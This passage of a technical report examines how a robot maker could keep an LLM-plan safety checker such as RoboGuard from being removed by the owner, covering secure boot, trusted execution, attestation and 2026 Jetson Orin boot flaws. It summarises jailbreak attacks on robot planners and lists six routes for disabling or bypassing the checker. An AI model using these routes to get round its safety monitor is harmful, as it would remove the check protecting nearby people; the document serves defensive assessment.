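# Secure boot, trusted execution and attestation as ways to keep a safety checker on a robot

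## What a plan checker does and how an owner could remove it

A plan checker is a program that examines the actions an AI model has chosen for a robot and blocks or changes those that break safety rules. It is used in robots that take instructions in ordinary language, where a large language model, the planner, turns a request like "wash the dishes" into a sequence of actions. An attacker can mislead the planner. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that got a kitchen robot's planner to propose putting a cellphone in a kettle or cutting someone's hands.

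Secure boot, trusted execution environments and remote attestation are techniques for controlling which software a device runs, or for checking remotely which software it is running. Phones, game consoles and cars already use them, and a robot maker could use them to keep a plan checker in place after the sale. But the person with the strongest reason to remove the checker may well be the owner, who has physical access to the robot and can open it up.

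### RoboGuard as an example

RoboGuard is a research system that sits between the planner and the robot. It starts from short, general rules to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. No program can test a plan directly against rules this general, because whether "go to region 12" causes harm depends on who is standing there.

In the first stage, a language model receives the rules, the list of commands the robot accepts, and a map of the surroundings whose nodes stand for regions and objects. It reasons through the scene step by step, then rewrites the rules as specific constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The constraints consist of robot actions and a few operators: `!` means "not", `->` means "implies", `G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually". For example, `G(!goto(region_1))`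 means the robot must never enter region 1. A rule against blocking an exit becomes `G(goto(exit) -> F(!goto(exit)))`, which means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later leave.

The second stage is an ordinary algorithm with no language model. It converts the constraints into an automaton with a finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states. A plan is a string of actions w₁w₂…w_T, and a transition function determines how each action moves the automaton from one state to the next. The plan satisfies the constraints if the automaton ends in an accepting state. If the plan fails, the algorithm looks for an alternative that meets every constraint and departs as little as possible from the user's request. If it finds none, it rejects the plan.

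The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places RoboGuard in a reasoning loop that runs about once a second, above a reflex loop that runs about a hundred times a second. The reflex loop keeps the robot within numerical bounds, such as a minimum distance between gripper and laptop, but does not represent what a laptop is or why the distance matters. A robot that loses its plan checker may therefore still avoid walls and keep its balance while it carries a knife to the wrong person.

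Other checkers divide the work differently. In an earlier system, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024), a person states the constraints in English, a language model translates them into logical formulas, and the person verifies the formulas. A monitor then removes any unsafe action and sends an explanation to the planner, which tries again. Altaweel and colleagues use a second language model instead of formulas. It judges each step in turn and records what has happened to each object, so it can notice when a plan puts bleach in a cup and later serves coffee in it. *RoboSafe* (2025) also checks before every action, and can insert a corrective step before the original plan resumes. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds a gate that stops some commands before they reach the planner. All of these checkers are software,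 and their protection depends on the robot running that software and obeying its verdict.

RoboGuard's designers tested it with seven harmful behaviours, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and covert surveillance. They wrote ten phrasings of each and tried every phrasing in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The attacks ranged from direct requests, through a fixed template that presents the request as a film role, to RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. In the adaptive versions, RoboPAIR also received information from inside RoboGuard.

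| Attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, sees RoboGuard's decisions | not measured | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also sees the map | not measured | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also sees the constraints | not measured | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, sees the full internal state | not measured | 5.2% |

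The main result is the fall from 92.3% to 2.3%, with the robot still completing every safe task. In a test of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

These are good results against attackers who type instructions to the robot. Even the strongest attacker in the table can only read RoboGuard's internal state. Nobody in the tests edits the rules, deletes the program or unplugs the computer it runs on. If an owner does any of those, the results in the left-hand column apply instead of those in the right-hand column.

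The designers call the language model in the first stage a "root-of-trust LLM" because it is shielded from the user's prompts, so nobody can use them to manipulate it. The term could be confused with the hardware described below, but the model is still a program with a file of weights. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A robot that has to work offline would need a local model, whose weights would sit on a disk that the owner can access.

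### An invented robot

Suppose a company sells a humanoid robot with two computers. The main computer runs the planner and the plan checker. It receives camera images, updates its map of the surroundings and sends approved actions to the second computer, which handles balance and turns "walk to the table" into joint movements many times a second. Each of the robot's 29 joints has a motor controller, a small computer that turns commands into motor current. All 29 controllers share one bus, a set of wires that carries messages from the balance computer. The robot has a network link, but the owner may leave it off.

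The maker wants the checker to examine every plan for as long as the robot works, but the owner wants to remove it. An owner may want this without intending harm, because a robot that keeps refusing harmless chores will annoy many people. Altaweel and colleagues report an earlier finding that existing defences often miss harmful plans or raise false alarms.

### The basic tools of device security

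A cryptographic hash function H takes a file of any size and returns a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one character in the checker's rules produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, and with a sound 256-bit function, trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The robot can therefore store a 32-byte hash and later use it to check whether many gigabytes of model weights are still the ones the maker shipped.

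Checking a file against a stored hash only helps if the owner cannot replace the stored hash too. Digital signatures address this problem. The maker keeps a private key *sk* secret and puts the matching public key *pk* in every robot. To sign a file *m*, the maker computes s = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). The robot runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), s), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* produced s for exactly that file. The owner can read *pk* from the robot but cannot use it to produce signatures. To run an altered file, the owner has to replace *pk* or make the robot skip the verification.

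Some piece of code must perform the first verification, and nothing verifies that piece. The hardware and fixed code that every later check relies on are called the root of trust. They usually include a boot ROM and fuses. The boot ROM holds the first code a chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Fuses are bits that can be written only once, and they can hold a hash of the maker's public key. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, says that a root of trust can provide a basis for firmware checks without showing that the chip itself is free of malicious changes.

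Secure boot applies these parts in sequence when the robot starts. The boot ROM verifies the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A planner or checker that loads later is not automatically verified. Feng and colleagues note that AI model weights typically load after boot and need their own check.

Secure boot controls which software starts, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect a program as it runs. A TEE is a part of a processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. *CyFence* (2025), which applies TEEs to industrial controllers, lists four requirements: a secure processor, secure boot for the code inside, secure storage for things like keys, and protected channels to the outside. A checker in a TEE could in principle stay intact even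 if the owner has full administrator rights over the rest of the main computer.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software a device is running. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The device's hardware signs that number together with hashes of the software it has loaded, using a private key designed never to leave the chip, and the outsider compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report from when the robot ran the expected software. Feng and colleagues warn against confusing attestation with device authentication, which identifies the robot but doesn't show what software it runs. Unlike *pk* in secure boot, the attestation key must stay secret even though it is stored in hardware the owner possesses, and someone who extracts it can sign false reports.

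### When the owner is the adversary

Engineers built these tools mostly to protect an owner from somebody else, as the attacker models in the research literature show. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) assumes an adversary who can control all of a device's software, even by cable, but excludes physical changes to the hardware and the ROM. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) excludes invasive attacks on the silicon because they are rare, expensive and specific to each chip. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) does consider attackers next to the machine, but the rightful owner is the victim in each of its examples, which are an employee who plugs in an infected device, an impostor on company premises and a supplier who swaps a part in transit.

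*A Holistic Approach to Enhanced Security and Privacy in Digital Health Passports* (2021), a paper about vaccination certificates on phones, assumes that nobody except the legitimate owner can extract keys from the phone's secure hardware or use them. It also assumes that the owner can use the hardware as they please and, with enough effort, may be able to extract the keys.

Software companies that fight piracy and cheating have faced this problem for decades and call it the man-at-the-end attack. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has full control over the machine, works in a private lab with debuggers and simulators, and can switch off any protection that the operating system provides. The robot's owner is in the same position, with some further advantages. Nobody interrupts the work,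 so it can take a year. A determined group can buy three robots and wreck two of them to learn how to open the third. The owner can also decline updates and keep the robot off the network, and the maker then has no way to repair a flaw or hear about it.

### Six ways to lose the checker

The most obvious way to remove the checker is to alter the software. An owner who can write to the main computer's storage can delete the checker, or change the program that calls it so that every plan counts as approved. A subtler way is to leave the checker in place and edit its rules. RoboGuard's developers made this easy so that it could suit different jobs, and in a disaster-response test they left out the privacy rule and ran it with two others. That setting is sensible for a rescue team, but an owner could use the same flexibility to disarm the checker while it appears to work normally.

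If the maker has signed the software, the owner must defeat the boot chain before any altered copy will start. Feng and colleagues list the usual weak points. Makers fit debug ports for repairs and sometimes leave them open, which may let someone read memory or bypass secure boot. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock, or aims a laser at the chip, to make it skip or corrupt an instruction. If that instruction is part of the signature check, unauthorised software may load.

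To remove a checker that runs inside a TEE, an owner has to break the TEE's isolation. The flaw that makes this possible can be in the processor, in the software inside the TEE, or in how the maker configured the system. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) criticizes the isolation features in off-the-shelf processors and notes that one common type works only in well-configured systems.

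The owner can also deceive the sensors without changing any program. A plan checker judges plans against a map built from camera images. In RoboGuard's physical tests, a robot ordered to collide with a person faced no constraint until it had seen a person and its map included one. An owner could keep that constraint from appearing by feeding the cameras a picture of an empty room or by tampering with the map. The RoboGuard paper lists this dependence on an accurate map as a limitation, and Altaweel and colleagues likewise assume that their checker has access to the current state of the world. Signed software does not prevent this attack, because the unmodified checker is still running and reasons correctly from false information.

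The owner could also bypass the main computer. Its approved actions travel over a cable to the balance computer, and joint commands travel over the bus to the motor controllers. If the balance computer or motor controllers accept any well-formed message, the owner can connect a laptop and send them messages directly. The plan checker may still run correctly on the main computer, but that computer would no longer control the robot's movement. Feng and colleagues describe hardware devices on the line to a motor that intercept or modify its commands.

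Last, the owner can run a different model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and some of these can control a robot. An owner who runs one on a separate computer still needs a way to send commands to the motors, but does not need to break or even understand the maker's checker.

Closing one of these routes therefore doesn't show that the other five are closed. The claim that "the checker cannot be modified" covers only software. Even if it is true, an owner might still be able to make the robot do anything through a cable plugged into its back.

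### One robot or all of them

A successful attack matters more if other people can repeat it. A reusable attack is one that other owners can carry out with software or a cheap standard tool once someone has published it. A per-device attack needs skilled hardware work on every machine.

Basile and colleagues separate the phase in which attackers find a way in from the phase in which they exploit it. With a reusable attack, different people can carry out the two phases. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, 5% of the owners want the checker gone, and 1% of those owners have the skill to remove it by hand. A per-device attack would remove the checker from five robots, while a reusable attack developed by one skilled person would eventually remove it from 500. The difference is somewhat smaller if repair shops carry out per-device attacks for a fee, because owners then don't need the skill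 themselves.

Casual and skilled owners also differ in how far into the machine they go. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* uses a scale from the security non-profit OWASP that separates people who can touch a machine from people who can reach its internal components. Every robot owner can in principle reach the internal components, but most will only plug in a cable and follow a guide. A maker who blocks only attacks made over a cable therefore still stops most owners, at least until someone publishes a guide to a deeper attack.

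How hard an attack is to repeat depends partly on how the maker stores secrets. IOActive (2025), a security company, developed an invasive attack on the one-time-writable memory inside a microcontroller. It judged that the attack adds little risk for products with a different secret in each device. If all the devices share one secret, an attacker who extracts it from a single unit has the secret for the entire product line. This is a reason to give each unit of the invented robot its own attestation key, even though doing so complicates manufacturing.

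A maker can correct a flaw in ordinary software with an update, provided the owner installs it. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* observes that a broken hardware mechanism is typically very hard or impossible to fix, so every system that relies on it stays vulnerable. The boot ROM is the extreme case, because neither the owner nor the maker can change it.

### What would count as success

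Whether these protections work depends on what they are meant to achieve. Basile and colleagues distinguish absolute requirements, such as never leaking a master key, from requirements with a time limit, such as keeping the key to a live broadcast secret for five minutes. Other requirements are economic, such as making it more expensive to run illegal copies than to buy licences.

For the robot, absolute prevention means that no owner ever gets a plan past the checker. That is a very strong claim, because an owner has six routes to try and unlimited time, so anyone who hears it from a maker should ask which routes it covers.

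Delay is a more modest aim. The checker might resist removal for as long as the maker sells and supports the robot, or just long enough for someone to design a better checker. Delay is less useful for a robot than for a film, because a film loses most of its commercial value in months, whereas a five-year-old humanoid may be as strong as it was when it left the factory.

Raising the cost of removing the checker works if removal becomes more expensive than the alternatives, such as buying a robot that never had one. Commercial software protection has roughly the same aim. According to Basile and colleagues, its techniques are meant to delay attackers and reduce their expected return, not to stop them completely. The researchers found no accepted metric for how well such protections work, and they complain that vendors often forbid outside analysis by contract. If a maker claims that its protection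 would take an expert six months to break, the claim is therefore hard to check without hiring an expert to try.

The aim of detection is for somebody to find out that the owner has removed the checker, not to stop him from removing it. Attestation can do this for a robot that connects to a network. A robot that stays offline needs physical evidence, such as the break-trace meshes described in *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security. These meshes are fine conductive tracks that leave lasting evidence of tampering. An employer can send someone to inspect the robots in a warehouse, but a private owner who tampers with his own robot is unlikely to report it.

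## Signing everything the robot loads at start-up

Secure boot protects only the files that the start-up process verifies, and on a typical robot computer those files do not include the checker. One example is the NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer module that can run AI models without a network connection. Makers of robots, drones and industrial machines build it into their products. Suppose the invented robot has one as its main computer.

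### The boot chain on a Jetson Orin

In the factory, the robot's maker generates a key pair and burns a 64-byte hash of the public key into fuses on the Orin's chip. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the company's guide for makers, a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a stored value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4. Call the fused value F. When the robot starts, the boot ROM reads the public key *pk*, the next program *m* and its signature *s* from ordinary storage. It runs *m* only if

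H(*pk*) = F and Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*) succeeds.

If the owner substitutes a different public key, the first test fails. If the owner alters the program, the second one fails.

Later stages repeat the signature check on whatever they load. *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists the firmware stages in order. Two small programs, MB1 and MB2, run first. Arm Trusted Firmware runs next. It separates the processor's secure side from the side that runs Linux. The last is UEFI, a large general-purpose firmware also used in PCs.

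| Stage | What verifies it | Whose key |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nothing | None |
| MB1 | Boot ROM | Maker's fused key |
| MB2 | MB1 | Maker's fused key |
| Arm Trusted Firmware | MB2 | Maker's fused key |
| UEFI | MB2 | Maker's fused key, or a separate vendor key |
| Operating system loader, kernel, hardware description, boot configuration, initial file system | UEFI | Maker's UEFI keys |
| Root file system, which holds Ubuntu Linux and the installed programs | Nothing, unless the maker adds a check | None |

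The fused key has no direct role after UEFI starts, and the robot then relies on a second set of keys. A platform key signs a key exchange key, which signs a database of accepted keys called db, and the keys in db sign the files. A list called dbx names keys and files that UEFI must refuse.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot's maker holds all of these private keys, but NVIDIA also lets a supplier and the robot maker split them. The supplier burns its own key into the fuses, signs the early stages, and builds the robot maker's public key into MB2 so that the robot maker can sign UEFI independently. The supplier's key is more powerful, because its holder can sign an MB2 that accepts a different UEFI. A robot maker who buys ready-fused modules should find out who holds that key. Makers can also add Microsoft's certificates to the UEFI database, which some plug-in hardware needs, but every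 extra certificate lets another organisation sign code that the robot will run.

### What an Orin does before anyone burns the fuses

A new Orin has none of the maker's keys in it, so it can't check the maker's signature. NVIDIA's installation tool leaves the boot images unsigned unless the maker supplies a key. Ishikiriyama's company, wolfSSL, ran its own boot program in place of UEFI on an Orin developer kit. She describes this as the earliest stage reachable on an unfused board, which suggests that NVIDIA keeps control of the stages before it. Anyone with physical access to the module can replace UEFI and the software that loads after it.

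A maker can truthfully advertise a chip with secure boot and sell a robot that doesn't use it. The fused key and the UEFI keys are separate settings, and NVIDIA strongly recommends turning on both. With only the UEFI keys, the protection lasts until the owner reinstalls the firmware. The fused key alone ensures that the early boot stages are genuine, but UEFI then starts any kernel it finds.

The order in which the factory burns the fuses also matters, because burning the one called `SecurityMode` blocks nearly all later changes to them. NVIDIA's shortest Orin example burns the key hash, the choice of signature scheme and `SecurityMode`, but not the fuses that control debug access, so a maker who copies it may be unable to change those later. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Issue with enabling secure boot and disk encryption -> USB timeout error*, a user reports that modules made after 2025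 arrive with some bits of the signature-scheme fuse already burned. This is only one customer's account, but it is a reason to read the fuses of a new batch before programming it.

### Where the signatures stop

The last files that UEFI verifies include the initial file system, often called the initrd, a small temporary set of files with a start-up script that finds the main disk, unlocks it if necessary and starts the full operating system. NVIDIA's list of files to sign does not include the root file system, where a maker would normally install the planner and the checker. An owner who can write to the main disk can therefore delete the checker without invalidating any signature in the chain.

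Disk encryption, a separate feature, closes part of the gap. The security company ONEKEY examined it in 2026, and Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes how a program in the Orin's trusted execution environment supplies the disk's passphrase at each start, so that even the person who installed the software never learns it. An owner who takes the disk out of the robot sees only scrambled data. But encryption doesn't show who wrote a file. Someone who obtains the key, or gains administrator rights while the robot is running, can save an altered checker, and the robot will decrypt and run it at the next start.

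A hash tree does detect the change. Suppose the checker uses a local language model whose weights fill 16 GiB. The maker divides the file into 4,194,304 blocks of 4 KiB and computes a 32-byte hash of each. A block holds 128 hashes, so the hashes fill another 32,768 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 256 more, then 2, then 1, and the hash of that last block is the root hash. The tree takes up about 129 MiB, less than 1% of the size of the weights. To verify any one block, the robot computes five hashes, one for the block and four on the way up, and compares the result with the root hash. The Linux feature dm-verity does this every time it reads from the disk.

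The maker still has to sign the root hash, and the obvious place for it is the initial file system, which UEFI already verifies. The tree then protects the weights as long as the start-up script turns verification on. The tree works only for data that doesn't change, so logs, maps and the owner's settings have to be stored on a different part of the disk.

A signed manifest is simpler than a hash tree. The maker signs a list of file names, versions and hashes, and a verified program checks the files against the list before using them. This suits files that differ between robots. However, a file can change after the program has checked it, and the manifest check would miss a change that a hash tree would catch at the next read from disk.

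For the invented robot, the inventory looks like this:

| Item | Does the Orin's standard secure boot verify it? | How the maker could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker program and its libraries | No | Hash tree over a read-only system partition |
| The program that sends each plan to the checker | No | The same hash tree |
| Rule file | No | The same hash tree, or a manifest if there are several rule sets |
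| Checker's model weights | No | A separate hash tree |
| Calibration of joints and cameras | No | A manifest for each robot, with its serial number |
| Safety configuration, such as what happens if the checker crashes | No | Signed manifest |
| Owner's settings, such as language and room names | No | No signature, but strict limits on what signed programs accept |
| Options that UEFI passes to the kernel | Only in part, because stored firmware settings can change them | Signed options and a locked firmware menu |

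Rule files are awkward to sign because different customers need different rules. For example, a maker might sign a set for rescue teams that omits the privacy rule. If every robot accepts that signature, a private owner can install the rescue rules on a robot at home. The maker can prevent this by listing the serial numbers of the permitted robots in the signed file.

Calibration changes whenever someone replaces a joint or a camera. If only the factory can sign the new values, every repair depends on the factory. As a compromise, a signed program could accept unsigned corrections within narrow limits, say two degrees for a joint, and require a signature for anything larger. Setting the exact limit would require tests of how far off the calibration can be before the checker misjudges where a person is standing.

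### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone with a copy of the private key that matches the fuses can sign a replacement for every program that loads after the boot ROM, and so can remove the checker from every robot in the product line without finding a security flaw.

An Orin can hold the hashes of three such keys, and it accepts software signed with any key that the maker has not revoked. To be able to revoke keys later, the maker has to burn all three hashes in the factory. It can then permanently revoke the first two keys, but not the third. The edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* that covers the newer Jetson Thor lists sixteen keys, fifteen of them revocable.

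This suggests that the maker should use the first key for ordinary releases and keep the last one offline in a safe. If the first key leaks, the maker can revoke it with an update signed by the second key. The revocation only takes effect on robots that install the update, and an owner who wants to use the leaked key will refuse it. The maker therefore has almost no way to undo a leak on the robots whose owners most want the checker gone, but it can still protect robots that have not left the factory. If the last key leaks, the maker cannot protect even unshipped robots whose chips already have that key's hash in the fuses.

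A maker who burned only one key and then loses it can no longer sign firmware for the early stages, so any flaw in them stays for the life of the robot. The maker can still update the kernel and the initial file system, because those are signed with the UEFI keys. A maker who burned three keys can sign with another. Keys may also be lost if the maker goes bankrupt and nobody takes them over along with the customers.

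NVIDIA warns makers that a device's security depends on how well they protect the file containing the signing key. A file is easy to copy from an engineer's computer. A hardware security module avoids this by storing the key in a separate device and signing there, so the key never leaves it. Release 36.4.4 of Jetson Linux, NVIDIA's operating system package for its Jetson computers, added support for signing boot images this way. An intruder in the maker's network could still use the security module to sign a bad image, so the maker also needs a second person to approve each release and a record of everything the module has signed.

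### Old versions that are still validly signed

Suppose version 5 of the robot's software has a security hole in its start-up script, and the maker fixes it in version 6. The signature on version 5 remains mathematically valid, so an owner who kept a copy can try to reinstall it and use the hole. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide for its car computers, gives this risk as the reason for barring obsolete software from running.

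The usual remedy is a hardware counter, typically stored in fuses, that holds the minimum version number allowed to start and can only rise. Each program carries a version number, and the robot does not start a program whose number is below the minimum. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection through Ratcheting* calls this comparison a ratchet check. The maker should raise the minimum only after the new version has run successfully, so that the robot can still start the old version if the update is faulty.

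The Orin does not have enough fuses to give every program its own counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains that a configuration table accompanying MB1 holds the minimum versions for MB2 and later components, such as UEFI and the trusted operating system. An assessor should ask what stops an owner from restoring an old table together with the old programs. The maker must also burn a fuse called `OptInEnable` to turn on ratcheting. NVIDIA's shortest Orin example does not include this fuse, so a maker who follows it gets signatures without protection against old versions.

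The initial file system needs separate attention, because UEFI checks it against the db and dbx lists, and an old copy signed with a key that is still in db will pass. To retire that copy, the maker can sign the new release with a new key and put the old key in dbx. PC makers also have to retire old signed software. Sarvepalli (2026), writing for the CERT Coordination Center, an organisation that handles vulnerability reports, describes signed UEFI programs that attackers could use to get around secure boot. The manufacturer GIGABYTE responded that it would remove its program from future update packages. This does not affect copies already in circulation, and Sarvepalli advises administrators to make sure that dbx blocks them.

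None of this forces anyone to update. If the robot has never installed version 6, its counter has not increased, and version 5 still starts.

### A permanent lock or an official developer mode

Once the fuses are burned, neither the owner nor a repair shop can install a different operating system. In two cases, this kind of lock gave a skilled person a respectable reason to break it. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) describes a television box whose recovery mode accepted only messages that NVIDIA had signed. Only NVIDIA's factories could officially restore a broken one, so Lu repaired it by using a flaw in the boot ROM. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes Katze's attack on the boot chain of Magic Leap's headsets, which she began after the company shut down the activation servers and left the headsets nearly useless.

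A developer mode is an official way to unlock the robot. With one, people who want to run their own software no longer need to search for a flaw. Some of them have the skill to find one, and once they publish it, owners with worse intentions can use it too. But a developer mode also gives owners an approved way to remove the plan checker, and the maker can't reliably tell a hobbyist from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour.

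The choice depends largely on what the robot can do after unlocking. If the motor controllers hold an unlocked robot to low speed and force, losing the checker matters much less, and a developer mode is probably the better option. If an unlocked humanoid keeps its full strength, it can use that strength without the checker, which the boot chain was meant to prevent. In either case, unlocking should erase the robot's attestation key and leave a permanent mark. The Orin has fuses reserved for the maker that can hold this mark, but the maker would have to confirm that the chosen fuse stays writable after the factory lock, as NVIDIA says some do.

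The maker could also sell a separate developer model with a different key in its fuses. Ordinary robots then won't run developer software, and the maker knows who has the developer models until they are resold.

### The Jetson failures of 2026

Researchers had previously found flaws in the Jetson firmware that is supposed to check what loads at boot. In February 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of CVE-2024-0148, a high-severity flaw that let someone with physical access load untrusted code in the recovery boot mode. A reply on NVIDIA's forum, in *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX*, suggested that the flaw affected the wider Orin family and recommended version 36.4.3. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-33182, an authentication flaw in UEFI in releases up to 35.6.2.

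In the 2026 failures, by contrast, the signature checks worked. UEFI loaded an initial file system with a valid signature, and the start-up script inside it then gave control to an attacker.

NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24154 on 31 March. Its entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) classes the flaw as command injection, meaning that the script treated outside input as instructions. An attacker with physical access and no password could run code during start-up. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), a companion flaw was that the start-up code failed to disable the program that supplies the disk key from inside the trusted execution environment. This could expose confidential information.

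Amichai Yifrach, a security researcher, discovered both. A press release for his training course, ABNewswire's *Th3_H1tchH1ker Breaks NVIDIA Jetson Orin Secure Boot* (2026), explains that a bad start-up parameter made the script open an administrator console instead of halting. From that console, an attacker could watch the disk being unlocked and copy the key. The release also lists four further weaknesses, including a firmware menu without a password and debug output that reveals too much, and presents them as signs of a systemic problem. Yifrach has an interest in that claim because the release advertises his course, but the next discovery supports it.

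ONEKEY found that flaw on 13 May, six weeks after NVIDIA had published the March ones. The same start-up script read an unsigned configuration file and treated part of its text as a command. This again gave an attacker an administrator console and access to the disk key. Kaiser notes that secure boot made no difference, because the vulnerable code was NVIDIA's own and the robot trusted it.

| Flaw | Made public | Severity out of 10 | Affected Jetson Linux releases | Fixed in |
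|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24154 | 31 March 2026 | 7.6, High | Before 35.6.4, 36 series before 36.5, and 38.2 | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 |
| CVE-2026-24153 | 31 March 2026 | 5.2, Medium | Earlier releases in the same series | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 |
| ONEKEY's finding, no CVE number at publication | 3 September 2026 | 7.0, High | 35.6.4, 36.5.0, 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0, 39.2.0 | 35.6.5, 36.5.2, 39.2.1; nothing yet for the 38 series |

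All three affect the Orin, the older Xavier modules and the newer Thor. The September list of affected releases includes those that fixed the March flaws, so a maker who had installed every update was still exposed. The 38 series, which runs only on Thor modules, had no fix when ONEKEY published.

ONEKEY reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 20 May. NVIDIA confirmed on 17 June that it could reproduce the problem, and wrote on 13 August that it had a fix but would probably miss the agreed 90-day deadline. ONEKEY allowed two more weeks and published on 3 September, 106 days after its report. A robot maker then has to build the fix into the robot's own software, test it, sign it and persuade owners to install it.

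The severity scores understate the danger when the owner is the adversary. The March score is relatively low because the attacker needs physical access to the machine, which an owner has every day. Under the same formula, CVE-2026-24154 would score 9.3 if the attacker needed only local access. Experts disagree even on the score for physical access. NIST, the American standards institute, judged that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, which lowers the score to 6.8.

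On the invented robot, an owner could use any of the consoles to defeat the checker. An owner with administrator control before the main disk is mounted can change the rules, the weights or the program that calls the checker. A hash tree may not help, because the start-up script has to turn it on. Measured boot might not show anything odd either, because the robot has loaded exactly the files its maker signed. If an owner copied the disk key before installing the fix, that key still works unless the update re-encrypts the disk with a new one.

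Both console attacks needed someone at the machine to change the start-up options, so locking those options is an obvious defence. Makers who cannot update immediately can follow Kaiser's advice to block access to the firmware menu and set a password on it. Kaiser also recommends burning the maker's own value into a fuse called `OemK1`. The Orin uses this value to derive the key that protects some stored settings, and with the default value an attacker could replace those settings directly. A third flaw in the March bulletin, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) rates at 8.3, was also an insecure default. It could expose encrypted data across devices that share a machine ID.

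A more thorough remedy is to have less code in the boot chain. Ishikiriyama's program takes up tens of kilobytes and replaces a UEFI stage of several megabytes, including its menu, network functions and command shell. She works for the company that makes the program. In September 2026 the program could not yet start a full Linux system from the Orin's storage. The company's other version runs on top of UEFI and puts the kernel options in a signed manifest, so altering them invalidates the signature. That would probably have blocked both console attacks, though a start-up script that runs text from an unsigned file would still be unsafe.

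### Evidence that the chain is complete

An assessor checking whether a maker's boot chain is complete should start with a robot bought from a shop, because development units often have different fuse settings. The maker should be able to read out the key hashes, the factory lock, the ratcheting setting and the state of the debug ports, and show that `OemK1` no longer has its default value.

The assessor should then ask for a list of every file the robot reads between power-on and the first motor movement. For each file, the list should name the program that verifies it, the key that program uses, and what happens if verification fails. The list should also include unverified files. The signed programs that read those files need the closest inspection, because the September flaw was in such a program.

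Tests on the robot are better evidence than the inventory list. The maker can change one byte in each item on the list, including the rule file and the weights, and show that the robot will not move. The maker can run the same check with a validly signed release from last year, a rule set signed for another serial number, and missing or damaged start-up settings. If the robot responds to missing or damaged settings by opening a repair console instead of stopping, it has the same kind of fault that Yifrach reported.

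The assessor also needs to find out from the maker who can sign a release, whether one person can do it alone, where the irrevocable key is kept, and when the maker last practised revoking one of the other keys. It would help to ask how many days passed before the maker released its own fix for the last serious Jetson flaw, and what share of the robots in use have installed it.

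## Running the checker where other software cannot change it

Secure boot verifies files as the robot loads them. An owner who later gains root access (full administrator control of Linux) can still alter the checker's code or rules in memory, or stop the program. To prevent this, the maker has to run the checker somewhere that Linux does not control. On a robot, the options are Arm TrustZone, a confidential virtual machine and a separate safety processor.

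### Arm TrustZone

The Orin's Arm processor includes TrustZone, a hardware feature that splits the machine into a normal world, which runs Linux, and a secure world, which runs a minimal operating system. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems*, explain that code in the secure world can reach everything, but code in the normal world cannot reach the secure world's memory. The hardware enforces this on the chip's internal bus, so even code with root access in Linux cannot bypass it.

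Each processor core runs one world at a time. When Linux executes a special instruction, a small program called the secure monitor switches the core to the secure world. The maker can also assign devices to the secure world. If a serial port belongs to the secure world, Linux cannot send anything through it. Interrupts, the signals that make a core stop its current work, can go to either world, and a timer interrupt sent to the secure world can take a core back from Linux.

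On a Jetson, the secure operating system is OP-TEE, an open-source project. According to NVIDIA's guide *OP-TEE*, a Linux program calls a trusted application, which a Linux background program loads from the ordinary file system into the secure world. An owner with root access can't rewrite the application once it is running, but he can delete its file, stop the background program, or edit the calling program so it never makes the call. The maker can build the checker into the OP-TEE image, which secure boot verifies. The owner then has no separate file to delete, but he can still skip the call.

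Isolation also doesn't stop Linux from making requests that the maker never intended, as with CVE-2026-24153, one of the March flaws on the Jetson. Because secure-world code can reach everything, a serious bug in any trusted application may expose the checker too, which is a good reason to keep the secure world small.

### Confidential virtual machines

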